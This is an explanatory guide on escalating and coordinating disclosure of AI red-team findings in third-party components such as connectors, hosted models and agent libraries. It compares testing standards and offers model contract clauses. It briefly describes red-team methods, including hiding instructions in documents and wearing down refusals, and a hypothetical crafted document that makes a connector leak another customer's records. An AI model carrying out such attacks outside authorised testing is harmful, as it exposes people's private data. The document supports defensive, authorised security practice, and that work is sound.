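# Escalation and coordinated disclosure when an AI red-team finding involves a third-party component

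## What is a third-party component in an AI system, and who is involved when one is faulty?

An AI red team is a group of people, or of AI agents they run, that an organisation has authorised to attack an AI system to find its faults. The organisation that commissions the test and runs the system is the client. Few clients build everything they run. A company that offers its staff an AI assistant will typically rent the language model, download free code that links the model to other programs, and buy the business software that holds its records. Each of these is a third-party component, meaning a part of the tested system that the client did not build and cannot repair at the source. A component's vendor is whoever makes or maintains it, including volunteers who give their code away.

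When such a component is faulty, the client can authorise tests of its own system but cannot correct the vendor's product, and other organisations that use the product may have the same fault without knowing it. The first response is escalation, in which the testers take the matter to people who can make decisions, and stop testing if they have to. Coordinated disclosure follows, in which somebody tells the vendor privately and the public learns of the fault once a fix exists or a deadline has passed.

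### What an AI red team does

In a conventional penetration test, the testers try to break into a computer system with its owner's permission. They scan the network for weak points and see how far they can get. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security, explains in *AI Red Teaming* that a conventional team tests whether an attacker can gain access, while an AI red team tests whether an attacker can get the system to act against its own constraints. AI red teamers write prompts, hide instructions in documents that the model will read, and wear down its refusals over a long conversation. A login either works or fails, but a model may break its constraints only partly, so the testers record how far it went and under what conditions.

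Many current systems are agents, meaning the model can take actions such as searching a database or sending an email. When testing agents, the testers also check whether an instruction planted in one component can trigger a harmful action in another. These tests soon involve other people's software.

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that AI red teaming and conventional red teaming should merge. They say most AI systems consist of one or more models inside many layers of ordinary software, and attackers go for the weakest point, whether that is a model or the software around it. They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on conventional red teaming. All of the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the conventional papers did. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, in which testers and client settle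 the rules of engagement (the written agreement on what the testers may attack, how, when, and whom they call). This is weak evidence about practice, because research papers are a poor guide to what commercial teams put in their contracts. But the lack of a reported pre-engagement stage would fit a field that began by testing single models, often with one company in charge of everything under test.

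Sinha and colleagues reject the view that AI is fundamentally different from other software and needs its own disclosure centres and reward schemes for people who report faults. For third-party components, their position seems the stronger of the two, because the faulty part is often ordinary software that the testers reached through a model.

### The layers, and who can repair each

There is no agreed list of the parts of an AI system. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, from New Zealand's cyber security agency, the NCSC, lists training data, model, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services, and warns that each may contain vulnerabilities. CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition on AI security, sorts responsibilities into five layers: business, information, application, platform and model supply chain. The following division is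 more useful for the narrower question of who can fix which part.

| Layer | What it is | Who can repair it at the source | What the client can do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | A model on someone else's servers, which the client reaches over the internet | The model's developer | Filter what goes in and out, or change model |
| Open weights | The numbers that make up a trained model, which the client downloads and runs | The developer, for later releases only | Retrain or replace its own copy |
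| Agent library | Code that lets a model work in steps and call other programs, often open source | The project's maintainers | Patch its own copy, or go back to an older version |
| Tool connector | A program through which the model reads from or writes to another system | The connector's vendor | Switch it off, or narrow its permissions |
| Retrieval store | A searchable collection of documents from which the system picks passages for the model | The client for contents and access rights, the vendor for the database software | Remove documents, tighten access |
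| Cloud service | Rented computing power and storage | The cloud provider | Change its own settings |
| Business software | The claims, payroll or email system behind the assistant | The software's vendor | Restrict what the assistant's account can reach |

Two of these rows are less tidy than they look. With open weights, as Sinha and colleagues note, nobody can mitigate a vulnerability after release, because the copies are already out of the developer's hands. The client can work on its own copy, but that does nothing for anyone else. An agent library raises a milder version of the problem. The client is free to patch the code it downloaded, yet every other user keeps the fault until the maintainers publish a correction. The maintainers may be a handful of people. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* covers such basics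 as setting up a team, a channel for reports and a private place to develop patches, and a tester should not assume that a given project has any of them. (OpenSSF is a foundation for the security of open-source software.)

The division of responsibility between vendor and customer also depends on the contract. Microsoft distinguishes three arrangements. A customer that buys a finished AI product, such as Copilot, manages how its staff use the service and secures the data. A customer that builds an application on Microsoft's AI platform must also secure that application. A customer that runs its own model on rented infrastructure is responsible for the model as well. The vendor could therefore be responsible for fixing a weakness in a model at one company, while the customer is responsible for fixing the same weakness at another.

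Even a component's name can be hard to establish precisely. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI faults and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Model developers told them that a name such as "Claude" covers several model families, versions and modes, which people reach through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. To repair a fault, the developers need to know which version the person used and how they reached it. Most reporting forms include only a field for the model's name or leave the other details to free text.

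### An example: the claims assistant

Suppose an insurer runs an assistant that helps its staff with claims. A hosted model reads the correspondence and drafts replies. An open-source agent library passes the model's requests to other programs. One of those programs, a document connector the insurer bought from a software vendor, fetches files for the assistant. The insurer itself wrote little more than the model's instructions and the screens its staff see.

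The insurer hires a red team. A tester submits a claim with a crafted document attached, and when the assistant processes it, the connector returns another customer's records.

The insurer can switch the connector off this afternoon, but it cannot correct the connector's code. It also does not yet know whether the stranger in the records is another of its own policyholders or a customer of another firm that uses the same connector. If the stranger is a policyholder, the insurer has exposed its own data and may be at fault, for example because of careless settings. If the stranger is another firm's customer, the testers are looking at data that the insurer never had authority over and could not have given them permission to see.

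### Vulnerability, flaw, finding, incident

People in this field use several terms for a problem, and reporting channels and duties depend on which term applies. Longpre and colleagues found that some channels accept only reports of vulnerabilities, some accept only reports of incidents, and others accept several types.

The international standard for vulnerability disclosure, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2018), defines a vulnerability as a behaviour or set of conditions in a system, product, component or service that violates an explicit or implicit security policy. The claims assistant meets this definition because the insurer surely has a rule that one customer's claim must not give access to another customer's file, and the rule counts even if nobody wrote it down.

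Longpre and colleagues use the broader term "AI flaw" for any conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. If the assistant recommended lower settlements for claimants with foreign names, that would be a flaw, even though no attacker is involved and no security policy is broken. Under this definition, every vulnerability in an AI system is also a flaw, including the connector fault, but many flaws are not vulnerabilities.

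A finding is a fault that the red team has observed and recorded, regardless of how serious it is or who is to blame.

Longpre and colleagues use the word "incident" only for a real-world event that "has resulted in harm, loss, or policy violations". If the insurer filled the test system with invented customers, no such event has occurred, and the testers have a vulnerability to report. If the records belong to a real person, confidential data has already reached people with no right to see it, which is a violation even if those people are honest and under contract. Testers often cannot tell at first whether the records are real, or whether someone else has already found the same route. It therefore seems safer to define an incident as any event that has harmed, or may be harming, real systems, data or people. Under that definition, the insurer should treat the example as an incident until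 it has checked.

### The parties and what they want

*The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* sets out five main roles in coordinated disclosure. It comes from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has carried reports between finders and vendors for decades. A finder identifies the vulnerability, a reporter notifies the vendor, the vendor makes or maintains the product, a deployer has to install the fix, and a coordinator helps the others work together. The finder and reporter are often the same person, but they need not be in a commissioned test. The red team is the finder and the insurer is a deployer, but either could be the reporter who notifies the connector's vendor.

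Each party has its own interests. In *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, an early attempt to write down good practice, Christey and Wysopal (2002) wrote that reporters may act from altruism, but also to gain fame, advertise their skills, or force an unresponsive vendor to act. A hired tester has some of these motives and also wants to get paid, keep the client and stay out of legal trouble. Christey and Wysopal also note that a consultant who discovers a problem in a product that a customer uses may be unable to confirm the fault properly, because the consultant has the product for only a short time.

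The client wants its assistant to be safe and its claims department to keep working. It also wants to stay out of the news and on good terms with a vendor it depends on. Nearly all vendors would like more time, but they differ in how they handle a report. Some, according to Christey and Wysopal, believe that public notice helps their customers despite the bad publicity. Others do not respond or fix the fault secretly, and some lack the skill to understand the report.

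The vendor's other customers want to know early enough to protect themselves, but they are in the weakest position because nobody has yet told them there is a problem. A coordinator can partly make up for this. According to Christey and Wysopal, it may have resources, credibility and contacts that the reporter lacks, and it can verify claims, settle disputes or act as the reporter's proxy.

Regulators must also be included, although they are not among CERT/CC's five main roles. They expect to be told about any event the law makes reportable, whether or not a fix exists. Longpre and colleagues cite Article 73 of the EU AI Act as one of the rules beginning to require AI incident reports.

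AI researchers seem to know these parties less well than software security people do. Many of the researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to were unaware of the reporting routes at OpenAI and Anthropic, and even fewer knew of coordinators such as CERT/CC. Some asked the team where to report a flaw that affected several developers. The answer was often "multiple reporting systems", with forms that ranged from 7 fields to 53. Eight of the 12 systems coordinate to some extent with other organisations, but recipients do not forward reports by default, so the finder has to notify each affected developer separately.

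### Coordinated disclosure in outline

CERT/CC describes coordinated disclosure as a process rather than an event. Participants repeatedly ask what they should do with what they know, and who else needs to know what, and when. The process ends when there is nothing left to do and nobody else needs to be told.

In the insurer's case the process would run roughly like this:

1. Discovery: the testers notice that the connector has returned the wrong records.
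2. Reporting: the testers or the insurer write to the vendor, or to a coordinator if the vendor cannot be reached.
3. Validation and prioritisation: the vendor reproduces the fault and decides how urgent it is.
4. Remediation: the vendor develops and tests a correction, and the reporter may confirm that it works.
5. Public awareness: the vendor publishes an advisory, often together with the reporter or coordinator.
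6. Deployment: the insurer and the vendor's other customers install the correction.

Until the fifth step, those who know about the fault usually keep to an embargo, an agreed period of silence that gives the vendor time to respond before attackers learn of it. The last step may take minutes and come before the advisory if the vendor hosts the connector itself, but it can take months if each customer runs its own copy.

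The fourth step assumes that the fault can be corrected, which is a fair assumption for a connector but may not be for a model. Sinha and colleagues observe that many of the best-known vulnerabilities of AI systems have no known fix. Their example is images altered so that a classifier mislabels them, a problem on which a decade of study had brought little progress. They add that conventional security has a few such cases too, including the Spectre weaknesses in processors. They recommend layers of protection around the model, longer disclosure periods and coordination among more parties.

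### Where the practice came from

CERT/CC has worked on disclosure since it was founded in 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. In the early years, people could report faults to CERT, whose staff processed the reports and eventually issued advisories. Many readers found these advisories too vague to use. In November 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a public mailing list where anyone could post the full details of a vulnerability. In *From subversives to CEOs*, Goerzen and Coleman describe how the list became a centre of the "full disclosure" movement. Supporters argued that full disclosure let system administrators defend themselves against methods the underground already knew, and that vendors would fix faults only under public pressure. Opponents replied that it armed attackers and came close to extortion.

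The supporters had some evidence. In 1997 a programmer released a tool that extracted scrambled passwords from Windows NT. Most of the security community agreed that the tool exploited a security flaw, but Microsoft denied that there was one.

Compromises appeared around 2000. In June of that year a hacker called Rain Forest Puppy published RFPolicy, which a chronology at the University of Fribourg describes as the first known attempt to formalise disclosure to the vendor. The policy aimed for cooperation and a joint announcement with a patch, but let the discoverer publish as much technical detail as he liked. In October CERT/CC announced that it would make faults public within 45 days, without the code to exploit them. Lemos (2000), in *CERT to disclose software flaws*, reported the change alongside the case of a researcher who had just given Microsoft 24 hours. CERT/CC's Shawn Hernan told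 him that the public had an interest in knowing the risk and that vendors had an interest in having enough time. Most later policies are attempts to balance those two interests.

For some years people called the compromise "responsible disclosure", which annoyed supporters of full disclosure because it implied that they were irresponsible. In July 2010 Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* replaced "responsible" with "coordinated". The company wrote that it wanted to get past an endless debate. The process hardly changed. Finders were still expected to report privately to the vendor or a coordinator, and to withhold details while the vendor worked on a fix. They could publish earlier if attacks were already under way, preferably giving customers the same advice as the vendor.

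### The two ISO standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have published two standards for this practice. ISO/IEC 29147, first published in 2014 and revised in 2018, covers the vendor's external communication, from receiving reports to publishing advisories. ISO/IEC 30111, *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability handling processes* (2019), covers the vendor's internal work between receiving a report and publishing an advisory.

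If the insurer writes to the connector's vendor, ISO/IEC 29147 applies when the message arrives. A vendor that follows this standard has published a disclosure policy, which must include a preferred means of contact but may leave out a disclosure timeline, so the insurer may not find a deadline there. ISO/IEC 30111 applies next. The vendor should have a response team that acts as the single point of contact, finds the division responsible for the connector and shares the report in confidence with those who need it. The vendor's internal policy should include a target schedule for the correction and safeguards against premature disclosure. When the correction is ready, ISO/IEC 29147 applies again, this time to the advisory.

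Both standards set requirements for vendors. A client can use ISO/IEC 30111 when drafting purchase terms, but neither standard obligates the insurer or its red team. ISO/IEC's technical report *Cybersecurity — Multi-party coordinated vulnerability disclosure and handling* (2022) applies both standards to cases with several parties, which is closer to the insurer's situation.

The standards may soon apply to more people. ISO and IEC registered a revision of 29147 in October 2025, and the proposed scope in ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity — Vulnerability disclosure processes* includes anyone who practises disclosure to reduce risk to a vendor's users. The working draft that will replace 30111, ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity — Vulnerability handling and disclosure processes*, applies to anyone involved in handling vulnerabilities. Both scopes would include a client and its testers, but would not by themselves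 determine what the client and testers must do.

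## What should be agreed before testing starts?

No standard yet settles what clients and testers must do about a faulty component, so they have to agree on it themselves, in the rules of engagement and the underlying contract. This is easy to do before the test. Once a tester has seen a stranger's records, the insurer, the testers and the connector's vendor want different things, and each will interpret vague wording in its own favour.

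### Why the client's permission is not enough

The insurer can permit attacks only on the parts of the claims assistant that it runs, not on the connector vendor's servers, which hold other customers' files. *Pre-engagement Interactions*, part of the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), which experienced testers wrote, warns that clients "do not speak for their third party providers". The testers therefore need the vendor's permission too. Without it, they may break computer-misuse law even with a signed letter from the insurer.

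Under the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), testers confirm before the first attack that the client owns every target, including the email server and the firewall, because companies often outsource these. A tester who skips this check may learn only after attacking a machine that it belongs to a hospital or a government agency.

The check is harder with an AI assistant. In a network test, the tester chooses an address and can look up its owner. In the claims assistant, the tester submits a document and the model then chooses which programs to call, so an attack can reach the vendor's servers unintentionally. A practical way to check each component is to ask whose machine would carry out the harmful instruction. The agent library that the insurer downloaded runs on the insurer's own machine, so the maintainers need not consent to a test of that copy, although their website and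 code repository stay off limits. The hosted model runs on the vendor's machine, as does the connector if the vendor hosts it.

### Three ways to get the vendor's consent

The simplest way to get the vendor's approval is to ask for it in writing. The State of California's *Security Assessment* includes a model letter to a third-party vendor. It names the testing firm, the dates and the systems, requests formal approval, and invites the vendor to send any restrictions. The insurer should also list the accounts the testers will use, and ask for a security contact who answers at any hour. It should ask what the vendor wants the testers to do if they see another customer's data. A letter that merely announces the test is weaker, because a vendor that doesn't reply has not consented.

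Large vendors often publish a testing policy instead of answering individual requests. The State of California links to policies from Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Salesforce. These policies change, so testers should keep a dated copy of the one they relied on. They should also check that it covers what they plan to do, since permission to scan a rented server may not cover manipulating a model. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) tells testers of commercial services to follow the provider's terms of use, stay within query limits and avoid attacks that could slow the service for others.

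The terms of a hosted model may forbid the prompts that red teamers write. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, says that AI companies often block safety research through restrictive terms or suspend researchers who report flaws. If the provider suspended the insurer's main account, the claims department would lose its assistant. Testing from a separate account that the provider knows about avoids this.

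The third way is to use a separate test instance, which is the best of the three for the connector. GovRAMP vets cloud services for US state and local governments. Its *Penetration Testing Requirements Guide* (2026) calls for testers to have two full customer accounts so that they can check whether one customer can reach another's data. The connector's vendor could set up two accounts as if for two insurers and fill both with invented claims. If a document in the first account then causes the connector to retrieve a file from the second, the testers have shown that it leaks data between customers, without retrieving any real person's file.

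NIST's 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (SP 800-115) warns that test and live systems usually differ in ways that lead testers to miss vulnerabilities. GovRAMP asks for accounts on the live service for the same reason. For the connector, the best option would be two invented customers on the live service, followed by a copy on the vendor's development server.

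If the vendor refuses permission or never replies, the connector is out of scope. The testers can still replace it with a dummy program that returns invented files, and check whether prompts can get the model to request a file it shouldn't. This doesn't test whether the real connector would return that file, and the final report should record that limitation.

### What belongs in the rules of engagement

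The agreement should start with a list of components. The Japan AI Safety Institute has testers sort the models, plug-ins and libraries into commercial services, open-source code and the client's own work, and record each plug-in's version and permissions. If the client has a software bill of materials (a machine-readable list of the parts in a program) or its AI equivalent, the testers should use it. For escalation and disclosure, the list also needs to show who can repair each part, who has consented to its testing, and where to report a fault in it. Finding where to report a fault takes minutes before the test but can take days afterwards.

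On scope, NIST wants the plan to name the systems that testers may and may not touch, and to state prohibited actions "in a way that leaves no room for interpretation". A written exclusion is not enough for an agent, because the agreement does not bind the model. If payroll is out of scope, the insurer should remove the assistant's password for payroll before the test begins. The same caution applies to red teams that use their own AI agents. If the system under test learns from its conversations, hostile prompts may leave it worse than before. The Japan AI Safety Institute advises discussing beforehand how far the client could restore it.

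Stop conditions have to be concrete enough for a tired tester to apply at two in the morning. "Serious findings" is too vague. For the claims assistant a workable list would be:

- a record appears that may belong to a real person or to another company
- the assistant acts on a system outside the agreed list
- there are signs that a real attacker has been in the system
- the service slows down or fails for people who are not part of the test
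- the vendor asks the testers to stop

Each entry should state how much of the testing stops. NIST recommends stopping when an incident occurs, but notes that in many cases organisations suspend only the work on the systems involved. Testers who find foreign records through the connector could perhaps keep testing the model's tone towards claimants. A separate procedure should cover what testers do in the first hours after a stop.

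The rules must also settle who may authorise a restart. NIST asks when testers who find an intruder and stop may resume, "and by whose authority". The leader of the red team is a poor choice, and so is the project manager, who usually has a launch date to meet. The insurer's head of information security is better placed, with a named deputy. If the stop concerned the vendor's systems, the vendor should agree as well, because it did not foresee what happened when it gave its original consent.

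PTES is the most exact of the guides on emergency contacts. Its list gives each person's name and role, whether they may discuss the test, two ways to reach them at any hour, and one secure way to send them files. It covers all the testers and their manager, two technical contacts and one senior manager at the client, and two technical contacts at each organisation under test. The organisation under test may not be the client, so the connector's vendor would have two contacts of its own on the list. A company that serves a hosted model to a very large number of customers is unlikely to name two people for one insurer. If it doesn't, the insurer should list the company's published security address and check before the test that somebody answers.

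PTES also requires encryption, and notes that encrypted email leaves the subject line readable. A subject line such as "Connector returns other insurers' files" reveals the finding even if the body is encrypted. The one exception to calling the client first is illegal material, such as images of child abuse. Testers report it to the police immediately, and only then tell the client, and they take no direction from the client about it.

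The usual advice is to prove that access was possible without taking any data, for instance with a screenshot of a database's structure or of file permissions. This is difficult when an assistant leaks a record in its answer, because the tester has already read it, and copies may remain in the assistant's logs and in the testers' own tools. OWASP's guide to red teaming generative AI (2025) recommends repeating an attack to see how reliably it works, because a model's output varies. But each repetition against the connector could expose another stranger's data. The rules should therefore say that testers repeat an attack only on invented data, and that if real data turns up, one observation is enough.

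NIST's list of what to record about the testers' actions covers the date and time, the tester's name, the testing and target machines, the tool, the command and any comments. The record of an AI test also needs the exact prompt, the versions of the model and connector, and the number of attempts.

### How five guides compare

| | PTES | NIST | Japan AI Safety Institute | GovRAMP | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
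| Third-party consent | Required for hosted systems | Usually required, in writing | Follow providers' terms, notify affected organisations | Required and documented; the cloud provider under test obtains it | "Necessary permissions from stakeholders" |
| Inventory and scope | Third-party providers, marked in or out of scope | Systems by address, with an exclusion list | Components by origin, plug-in versions, bill of materials if available | All components within the test boundary | Models and systems, with exclusions |
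| Stopping and restarting | No stop conditions, no restart rule | Criteria for halting, a process for resuming | Agreed stop/go criteria | Through NIST's template | Emergency procedures and rollback, as headings |
| Contacts | Two at each organisation under test, reachable at any hour | Primary and alternate | Agreed escalation flow | Escalation contacts on both sides, and contacts at affected third parties | Communication and escalation, as headings |
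| Evidence | Prove access without taking data; encrypt | Rules for logging, storage, transmission and destruction | Confidentiality and security terms in the testers' contract | Rules for sending and storing; mask sensitive data in reports | Data handling, as a heading |

All five cover getting permission in some form, but none of their rules for setting up a test make anyone responsible for telling a component's vendor about a fault in its product. PTES comes closest. It calls for a direct security contact at the cloud provider in case testers discover a vulnerability that may affect the provider's other customers, which is the insurer's situation. It does not specify whether the tester or the client should contact the provider, and it gives little guidance on code that a client downloads and runs itself.

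The NIST guide covers third-party networks and machines shared by several organisations, but it has no step for reporting a fault to the maker of a component. Its text calls for written consent from the third-party network's owner, but the signature page in its template requires, at a minimum, only the signatures of the test team's leader and the client's senior management. A client that only fills in the template will therefore not have a vendor's signature.

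The Japan AI Safety Institute's guide is the strongest on components, since it is the most concerned with how AI systems fit together. Its planning chapter calls for compliance with a provider's terms, but not for separate consent. It also calls for testers to share urgent vulnerabilities immediately with "relevant parties", but doesn't specify whether these include the provider.

GovRAMP is the strictest on permission. It forbids testing any asset without explicit, documented permission, and the rules of engagement must refer to every third-party agreement. Its rules assume that the client is itself a cloud provider seeking approval, and they generally excuse testers from re-examining a lower layer that GovRAMP has already authorised. That saves work, but a fault in the lower layer would then come to light only by accident. (Readers who follow its references should know that the NIST template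 is in Appendix B. One passage sends them to Appendix C, which is about application testing.)

OWASP encourages testers to probe third-party integrations and even package repositories, the public stores where developers download code. Its list for the rules of engagement covers permission in a single line and doesn't name vendors as stakeholders. A reader could easily take the encouragement as a reason to skip getting permission. OWASP has since added a separate red-teaming manual with an eight-phase method.

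A client could reasonably take its component list from Japan's guidance, its contact list from PTES, its halting and restart rules from NIST and its file of vendor agreements from GovRAMP, but it would still have to write its own section on reporting.

### The clauses that decide later disputes

The terms for telling the vendor belong in the contract because they have to hold after the test is over. Suppose the testers find the connector fault, but the insurer would rather say nothing because it is worried about its own liability. Whether the vendor hears of the fault may then depend on a confidentiality clause copied from an older agreement.

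NIST mentions that legal departments may require outside testers to sign agreements that forbid disclosure of sensitive information to "unapproved entities". Under such a clause, the connector's vendor and CERT/CC are both unapproved entities unless somebody has approved them. The clause is reasonable because the testers have seen the insurer's defences and perhaps its customers' data. But it should separate the insurer's secrets, which are its name, settings and records, from information about the vendor's product, such as the fact that version 4 of a connector mixes up its customers. Other insurers have a stake in information about the product.

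Clients usually expect to own what they pay for, but a contract that gives the insurer "all findings" would let it forbid the testers from reporting any of them. If the same red team then tested a second insurer with the same connector, the testers would know about a serious fault in their new client's system and be unable to mention it. A sensible contract gives the client its report and the details of its own system, lets the testers keep their general methods, and allows either side to report a fault in a vendor's product privately to the vendor under stated conditions.

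A testing firm's own disclosure policy can also conflict with the contract. Under its *Responsible disclosure policy*, HiddenLayer, which sells AI security and red teaming, publishes an advisory 60 days after its researchers discover a vulnerability or someone reports one to it, with a possible 30-day extension. The policy makes no exception for faults that researchers find during paid work. A client that hires a firm with such a policy should ask whether the policy or the contract prevails, and write down the answer.

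The client should normally report the finding to the vendor first, because it has a contract with the vendor and can say how the product was set up. The parties also need to agree what happens if the client doesn't report, which is harder. Giving testers the right to report on their own after a fixed period protects the vendor's other customers. Clients can fairly object that they lose control of the timing, perhaps while their lawyers are still working out whether they have suffered a breach. Giving the client advance notice and leaving its identity out of the report meets most of that objection, though a vendor with few customers may still guess who the client is.

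The parties should also agree on pay for time when testing is stopped, because testers who earn nothing during a stop have a reason to overlook a stop condition. PTES recommends adding 20% to the estimated time, partly because a significant vulnerability may require many meetings with many levels of management.

### Model wording for the claims assistant

The following clauses are a starting point for the insurer's lawyers. The periods are suggestions that both sides can negotiate.

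1. The Testers may attack the assistant, its instructions and the Insurer's copy of the agent library. They may use the document connector only through the two test accounts that the Vendor has provided, and only after the Vendor has agreed in writing. Everything else is out of scope.
2. If any stop condition in Schedule 1 occurs, the Testers stop the testing that Schedule 1 specifies and telephone the emergency contact. If neither that person nor the deputy answers within 30 minutes, the Testers telephone the senior manager on the list. They do not resume in the meantime.
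3. Only the Insurer's head of information security, or the deputy named in Schedule 2, may authorise a restart. The authorisation must be in writing. If the stop concerned the Vendor's systems, the Vendor must also agree.
4. The Testers keep the least evidence that will prove a fault. They do not search for more records, and they do not enter any record into an AI service that the Insurer has not approved. They encrypt all evidence and delete it 30 days after the Vendor has fixed the fault, unless the law requires them to keep it.
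5. The Insurer owns the test report and all information about its own systems and customers. The Testers own their tools and general methods. Nothing in this clause prevents a report under clause 6 or 7.
6. The Insurer will report a fault in the connector to the Vendor within five working days after the Testers tell the Insurer about it, or within one working day if there are signs that someone is exploiting it. The Testers will supply the technical details.
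7. If the Insurer has not reported the fault in that time, the Testers may report it to the Vendor, or to a coordinator if they cannot reach the Vendor. They will give the Insurer one working day's notice and will leave out its name, data and settings. Such a report does not breach confidentiality.
8. Neither party will discuss the fault publicly before the date that Schedule 3 allows. Schedule 3 replaces any disclosure policy that the Testers have published.
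9. The Insurer will pay for days lost to a stop at the normal rate.
10. The Insurer will not take or support legal action against the Testers for anything they do in good faith under these rules. This promise does not bind the Vendor.

The insurer's lawyers are more likely to strike out clause 7 than any other. If they do, the testers should at least ask for the right to report to a coordinator, which can approach the vendor without revealing who found the fault or where.

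### Safe harbour, and where it ends

Clause 10 is a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against testers who keep to stated rules. HackerOne runs programmes through which companies receive reports of faults. Its *Safe Harbor* describes a safe harbour as an organisation's statement that good-faith research is authorised and will not lead to legal action "from that organization". A typical safe harbour also waives the terms of service that would otherwise prohibit testing, as HiddenLayer does for research on its own products.

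The promise binds only the organisation that makes it. HiddenLayer says its safe harbour covers only legal claims under its own control. GitHub warns researchers that "we cannot bind any third party" and tells them to ask first if in doubt. If the testers send an attack through the insurer's assistant into the connector vendor's servers, the insurer's promise gives them no defence against the vendor. They need a promise from the vendor too, and the letter requesting consent is a good place to ask for it. GitHub may pass the substance of a report to an affected third party without identifying the researcher, but only after telling the researcher and receiving a commitment about how the third party will act.

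A vendor's public safe harbour is often not a substitute for individual consent when the testers are a hired team, because these offers assume an independent researcher who reports to the vendor alone. HiddenLayer, for instance, requires anyone who tests its products under the policy to give it at least 90 days' written notice before telling other parties. A commissioned red team has to tell its client the same day. The team would have to break one of these promises unless the vendor has agreed beforehand that the client may know.

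Safe harbour for AI research has improved. An earlier study described by Stanford HAI found that none of seven leading generative AI developers offered comprehensive protection for outside research. One difficulty was that older promises concerned security flaws, and it was unclear whether they covered someone who coaxed a model into harmful or biased answers. On 20 January 2026 HackerOne (2026) announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that organisations can use to authorise good-faith testing of their AI systems. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told the news site CyberScoop that it was meant to extend earlier protections, including the US Justice Department's policy on good-faith security research, to AI.

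A standard text saves lawyers' time, but each company must still decide to adopt it. Even then, according to HackerOne, the protection covers only the assets that a company's programme explicitly includes. The insurer's testers should therefore look up the hosted model's developer and the connector's vendor separately, check that the protection each offers covers the product and the planned kind of attack, and save a copy of the terms with the signed rules of engagement.

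## When should testers stop, and what should they do in the first hours?

The rules of engagement list the stop conditions, but during a test someone still has to recognise one and decide how much work to halt. Testers can do this more easily if they know the reason for each condition, because what happens may not match the list exactly.

### Five reasons to stop

The clearest reason to stop is finding a record that may belong to a real person. That person never gave the testers permission, and each further attempt could expose somebody else. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template* that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote for federal agencies requires researchers who encounter sensitive data to stop the test, notify the agency being tested immediately and disclose the data to nobody else. Testers can't always tell a real record from an invented one, so the insurer should mark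 its invented customers, for instance by starting all their policy numbers with the same unusual letters. Testers should then treat any record without the mark as real until someone has checked it.

If testers reach a system outside the agreed list, they are acting without permission, and going back in to clean up would be a second unauthorised entry. The *Vulnerability disclosure policy* of get.gov, which registers US government web addresses, allows researchers to exploit a fault only as far as necessary to confirm it and forbids them to use it to enter other systems.

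When there are signs of a real intruder, the testers' own attacks make it harder for the client's staff to pick out the intruder's traces. They may also alert the intruder, who could start deleting files. The testers should quickly check whether the traces are their own, using only their own records. The client's staff may also mistake a test for a real attack, so PTES recommends that someone at the target organisation know when the tests are running. This keeps its incident team from waking senior managers over an authorised test.

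Deciding to stop is simpler when the service is being harmed. The testers should stop even if they doubt that they caused the slowdown, because the people waiting for their claims did not agree to a test. Pausing is also a quick way to find out whether the test is the cause.

Testers should also stop when they find a severe fault in a component that other organisations use, even if they have seen only invented data. More attacks on the vendor's live service could expose its other customers. The vendor also needs to hear about the fault well before the final report, which may be weeks away.

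### How much to stop

During a full stop, no person or agent tests any system. A component stop halts only the work that could reach the faulty part. A component stop takes more care with an AI assistant than with a network, because the model may call the connector in response to a prompt about something else. The insurer should disconnect the connector or replace it with a dummy program before the testers continue with the rest of the assistant.

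The testers may also keep testing the faulty component itself if the client consents in writing. If the component runs on the vendor's machines, the vendor must consent in writing too. Further testing makes sense when all the data is invented and the question is narrow, such as whether removing one permission stops the leak. The client can't consent to testers looking again at another company's records.

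| Stop condition | What stops at once | What has to happen before a restart |
|---|---|---|
| A record that may be real | The component that returned it, and everything that can call it | The client finds out whose record it is, and the testers can work on invented data alone |
| A system outside the scope | Everything | The testers know how they got there, and the client has blocked the route |
| Signs of a real intruder | Everything | The client's incident lead agrees |
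| Harm to the service | Everything that puts load on it | The service is back to normal, with a lower limit on requests |
| A severe fault in a shared component | Attacks on that component | The vendor agrees in writing, or provides a copy to test |

If the testers are unsure which row applies, they should stop all testing and decide an hour later what can resume, because losing an hour unnecessarily does much less harm than accessing another stranger's file.

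### The case against stopping too readily

Suppose the insurer has bought ten days of testing and the connector leaks on the second day. If all testing stops while managers meet, the testers may never get to the rest of the assistant, and a real attacker wouldn't have waited. The finding may also be weak. A vendor can easily dismiss one odd answer that nobody has reproduced, and the testers can't tell from it whether the connector will return any customer's file or only the last one someone opened.

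The worry about coverage is fair if the rules halt too much. CISA's template requires researchers to stop once they establish that a vulnerability exists. That is reasonable for members of the public who test a government website, but a hired team that followed it would have to end its test after finding one vulnerability. With a component stop, the insurer loses only the connector tests. The 20% extra time that PTES recommends would add two days to a ten-day test, which may be enough to return to the connector later. If it isn't, PTES calls for a signed statement of work before any additional testing.

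The worry that stopping will leave too little proof is weaker. Opening a second real customer's record would add little to the proof. Without continuing the attack, testers can answer some of their remaining questions from the client's logs and most of the others by running tests with invented customers.

The testers lose time, because a vendor may need days to provide a copy. The delay matters little to the insurer, which has disconnected the connector, but the vendor's other customers are still using it. That is a good reason to telephone the vendor on the first day instead of waiting for complete proof.

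### Halting people and agents

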